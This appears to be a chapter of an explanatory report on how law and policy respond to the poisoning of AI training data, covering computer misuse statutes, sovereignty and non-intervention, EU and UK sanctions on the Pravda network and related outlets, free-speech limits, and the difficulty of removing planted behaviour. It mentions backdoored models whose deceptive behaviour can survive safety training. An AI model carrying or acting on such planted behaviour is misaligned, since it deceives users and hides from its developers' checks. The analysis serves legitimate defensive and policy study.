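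Most offences under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act require someone to use a computer without authorisation or beyond the authorisation they had. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also requires unauthorised access or an unauthorised act. A person who publishes a page on their own website does neither, because the developer's crawler visits the page and copies it.

A broader clause of the American law covers anyone who knowingly transmits information or code and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. A prosecutor might try to use it against someone who published text designed to plant a backdoor in a model. The defence could reply that the developer chose to collect the text, and the prosecutor would still have to prove that the text had damaged the model. This use of the clause appears to be untested in court.

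The legal basis for acting against an operation changes with its method. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Russian Intelligence Spear-Phishing Efforts* describes the seizure of 41 domains on the grounds that Russian intelligence agents and their proxies had used them for computer fraud and abuse. Spear-phishing means sending a tailored message to trick a particular person into giving away a password or opening a malicious file.

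In September 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that it was seizing 32 Doppelgänger domains. It argued that people and companies under US sanctions had benefited from American domain names, which violated sanctions law, and that payments for the domains and related services therefore violated money-laundering law. It also argued that the lookalike newspaper sites violated criminal trademark law. None of these arguments depended on hacking or on whether the articles were false, so they would not apply to a polluter who was under no sanctions and imitated nobody.

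Some newer laws cover deception that involves no break-in. Under Britain's National Security Act 2023, a person can commit the offence of foreign interference by making a misrepresentation on behalf of a foreign power, if they intend certain effects, such as interfering with an election. A court would need proof of the link to the foreign power, which is still the weakest part of the Pravda case.

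### Sovereignty and intervention

If another state has broken international law, the victim may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. If it hasn't, the victim is mostly limited to unfriendly but lawful steps such as sanctions or expelling diplomats.

Kurosaki, a professor of international law in Japan, describes three positions on when a cyber operation violates sovereignty. France and the 55-member African Union hold that any unauthorised access to a state's computer infrastructure is a violation, whatever its effects. Most Western governments require physical damage, a loss of function or interference with an inherently governmental task. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is currently a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided a clear position. Both want their intelligence agencies to remain able to operate in foreign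 networks.

Kurosaki argues that only the first position protects well against data poisoning. A poisoned model has no physical damage, nobody can show a loss of function until the planted behaviour appears, and tracing a later harm back to the poison may be impossible. A rule against unauthorised access would apply as soon as the intruder got in.

This argument is persuasive when a spy alters a developer's files, but it does not help against pollution by publishing. Kurosaki cites the $60 attack on datasets as evidence that poisoning is practical, but buying a lapsed domain does not involve unauthorized access to anyone's system. The rule he considers most protective would therefore not cover that attack, the Pravda network or planted comments. A rule based on effects might cover more. If planted pages made an electoral commission's chatbot give voters the wrong date, a government could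 call that interference with its functions, provided it could prove that the pages caused the error.

A separate rule, the ban on intervention, forbids a state from coercing another over matters that the other is entitled to decide for itself. *Revisiting Coercion*, a legal analysis from 2023, finds that every state that has recently published a position on how the ban applies in cyberspace treats coercion as essential. This makes it hard to argue that the ban covers propaganda, because a reader who believes a false story has not been forced to do anything. Kurosaki likewise thinks that secretly manipulating training data leaves a government free to choose its policies.

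The American lawyer Gary Corn disagrees. In the essay described in R Street's *Covert Deception, Strategic Fraud, And The Rule Of Prohibited Intervention*, he proposes treating strategic, covert deception as a form of coercion. He points out that domestic law often does something similar, by punishing fraud directly or by letting deception replace force in the definition of another crime. Someone who hands over money because of a lie has not chosen freely, and perhaps the same is true of an electorate that votes because of one.

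In a typical fraud case, the victim relied on the lie. To prove the same for a polluted chatbot, a government would need to trace the lie from a page to an answer and from the answer to a decision. States that run their own covert influence operations also have little reason to accept such a broad rule.

The ban on intervention also assumes that the interference is purposeful and that a state is responsible for it, according to a Lawfare article on the influence of algorithms. China's newspaper scripts have probably changed how models answer, but on that view they would not count as intervention because the effect appears to be accidental.

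Other rules may apply too. The *Study on International Norms for FIMI* (foreign information manipulation and interference), published in 2023 by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, lists human rights law and due diligence alongside sovereignty and non-intervention. Due diligence concerns what a state must do about harmful operations run from its territory. It could matter for companies such as TNSecurity because it draws attention to the country where a supplier is based as well as the country that paid.

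### Sanctions and seizures in practice

Governments have mostly avoided these disputes by using sanctions. On 15 July 2025 the EU added Shevchenko and TigerWeb to its sanctions list. According to EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats* (2025), the EU freezes any assets they have there, prohibits anyone from providing them with money or economic resources, and bars Shevchenko from entering. These measures make it harder to pay a European supplier, but they don't remove pages from the web. DFRLab still counted more than 150 Pravda websites in March 2026.

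The same EU decision covered the Foundation to Battle Injustice, the fake human rights group in the Demos audit. A year later, Nilsson-Julien reported that AI models were still repeating some of the group's claims.

British sanctions had a clearer but temporary effect. Two outlets with hidden ties to Russia, Euromore and Golos, stopped regular operations after Britain sanctioned them in December 2025. By May 2026, the UK government had identified and sanctioned two successors, Euroview and Govorit. A new site usually lacks the old one's inbound links and search ranking, so replacing a site sets its operators back. But pages from the old sites may survive in web archives, where AI developers can still collect them.

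Governments have also used sanctions to target infrastructure. Britain sanctioned AEZA Group in November 2025 for hosting the Social Design Agency's campaigns. On 16 November 2026 the EU added 31 names to its sanctions list for Russian destabilisation, including the agency and 24 of its staff. Martin explains that the agency had been under other EU sanctions since 2023, and the new listing would let the EU ban transactions involving physical equipment such as servers.

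On the same day, the EU put the group NoName057(16) on a different list, for cyberattacks. It had flooded websites with requests until they stopped working. Such an attack requires no password either, but it has a measurable effect on a particular machine. The EU listed the agency for interference operations, including creating Wikipedia-style sites, and did not need to show that any of them had changed a model.

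Domain seizures work faster than asset freezes, but only where a government has authority over the domain. American authorities can seize a .com address, because an American company runs that registry, but not a .ru address. The Pravda network has moved many of its sites to subdomains of news-pravda.com, so seizing that one domain would be unusually disruptive. Prosecutors would still need a legal basis, and the network could buy a new domain cheaply.

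### The free-speech objection

To go further, governments would have to restrict publishing itself. A law against publishing text to influence an AI model would cover propagandists, but also Germain's experiment, an advertiser's product pages and a water authority that posts its test results so that chatbots will find them. Filling a data void with accurate information is also an attempt to change what models write.

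A law limited to false statements would require officials or judges to decide what is false, often about a war or an election. One limited to foreign propaganda could infringe readers' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda.

*Information Operations under International Law* argues that states may limit the freedom to receive and impart information only under certain conditions. The EU has gone further than the United States. Its framework for sanctioning destabilisation now allows it to suspend the broadcasting licences of Russian outlets involved in disinformation, according to Kyiv Post's *Europe Targets Kremlin Disinformation, Cyber Networks in New Sanctions Push*.

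Rules against impersonation and secret state funding are easier to defend because officials can apply them without judging whether an article is true. But rules that force publishers to identify themselves can endanger dissidents who write anonymously. Such rules also would not cover a large, openly Russian encyclopedia such as Ruwiki, although a model can learn from it just as easily.

### Repairing a polluted system

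After an intrusion, a company can shut the intruder out, change its passwords and reinstall software from a clean copy. Finding every change may take months, but engineers usually know what the original files looked like.

A search provider can immediately drop a polluted site from its index, and the next answer will no longer draw on it. But the site's claims can remain elsewhere, so the answer may not improve, as happened in the Global Disinformation Index's small test of an exclusion list.

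Planted behaviour can't be deleted from a trained model the way a page can be deleted from a website. Filtering the model's output or making it search before answering doesn't change its weights, and further training removes only some planted behaviour. Kurosaki adds that safety training can even hide a backdoor's deceptive behaviour.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as pretraining proceeds, so they could in principle go back to a time before the model read the poison. If $n$ planted documents are scattered at random through the training text, the average share of training completed before the model reaches the first one is

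$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

A developer can try to remove the poison by going back to a version of the model saved before the first poisoned document and retraining from there. If poisoned documents are spread randomly through the training data, a single one appears halfway through the run on average. With 250, the first appears after about 0.4% of the run, so the developer would have to repeat almost all of the training. Going back is more practical if the poison arrived late, for example during fine-tuning. In either case, the developer must first know which documents to remove.

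Often the realistic repair is to clean the data before training the next model. This works only if somebody has identified the bad pages, because developers keep using old releases of Common Crawl, which can include pages that their owners took down years ago. A developer that has published a model's weights can release a corrected version, but it can't make people delete the copies they have already downloaded.

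### Blowback

Polluting public data can harm the polluter's own side, because developers in every country, including the polluter's, can use Common Crawl and Wikipedia. Intelligence officers call harm that returns to the side that launched an operation "blowback".

The risk to the polluter depends on its aim. A government that wants foreign models to repeat its account of a war probably wants domestic models to repeat it too, but it might still regret the result. If a Russian officer asks a chatbot whether Russia holds the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a false claim that Russia has captured it could get people killed.

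Data pollution can have its greatest effect in the polluter's own country when it is written in that country's language. The three copies of Wikipedia that Bloomberg linked to the campaign against Armenia's government were in Russian. If crawlers collected them, their text would have more influence on a model trained mainly on Russian than on one trained mainly on English, and Russian companies have the strongest reason to build models trained mainly on Russian.

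A polluter has an advantage over other developers because it knows what it planted. If it used a backdoor with an unusual trigger phrase, its engineers could search for the phrase and delete every document containing it. Propaganda is harder to remove because other people copy it. Judging by Waight and colleagues' results, a Chinese developer that blocked government and news domains would still miss most copies of the state's newspaper scripts.

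Polluters also use foreign models. The Russian operators whom OpenAI banned in October 2026 had relied on ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. If they had succeeded in making ChatGPT less accurate, their own reports could have suffered.

Blowback should therefore worry a government that depends on AI and wants to degrade foreign models in general, because it could not confine the damage to its rivals. It is a much weaker deterrent for a government that only wants its story repeated, and no deterrent for the founders of Poison Fountain, who want every developer's models to get worse.
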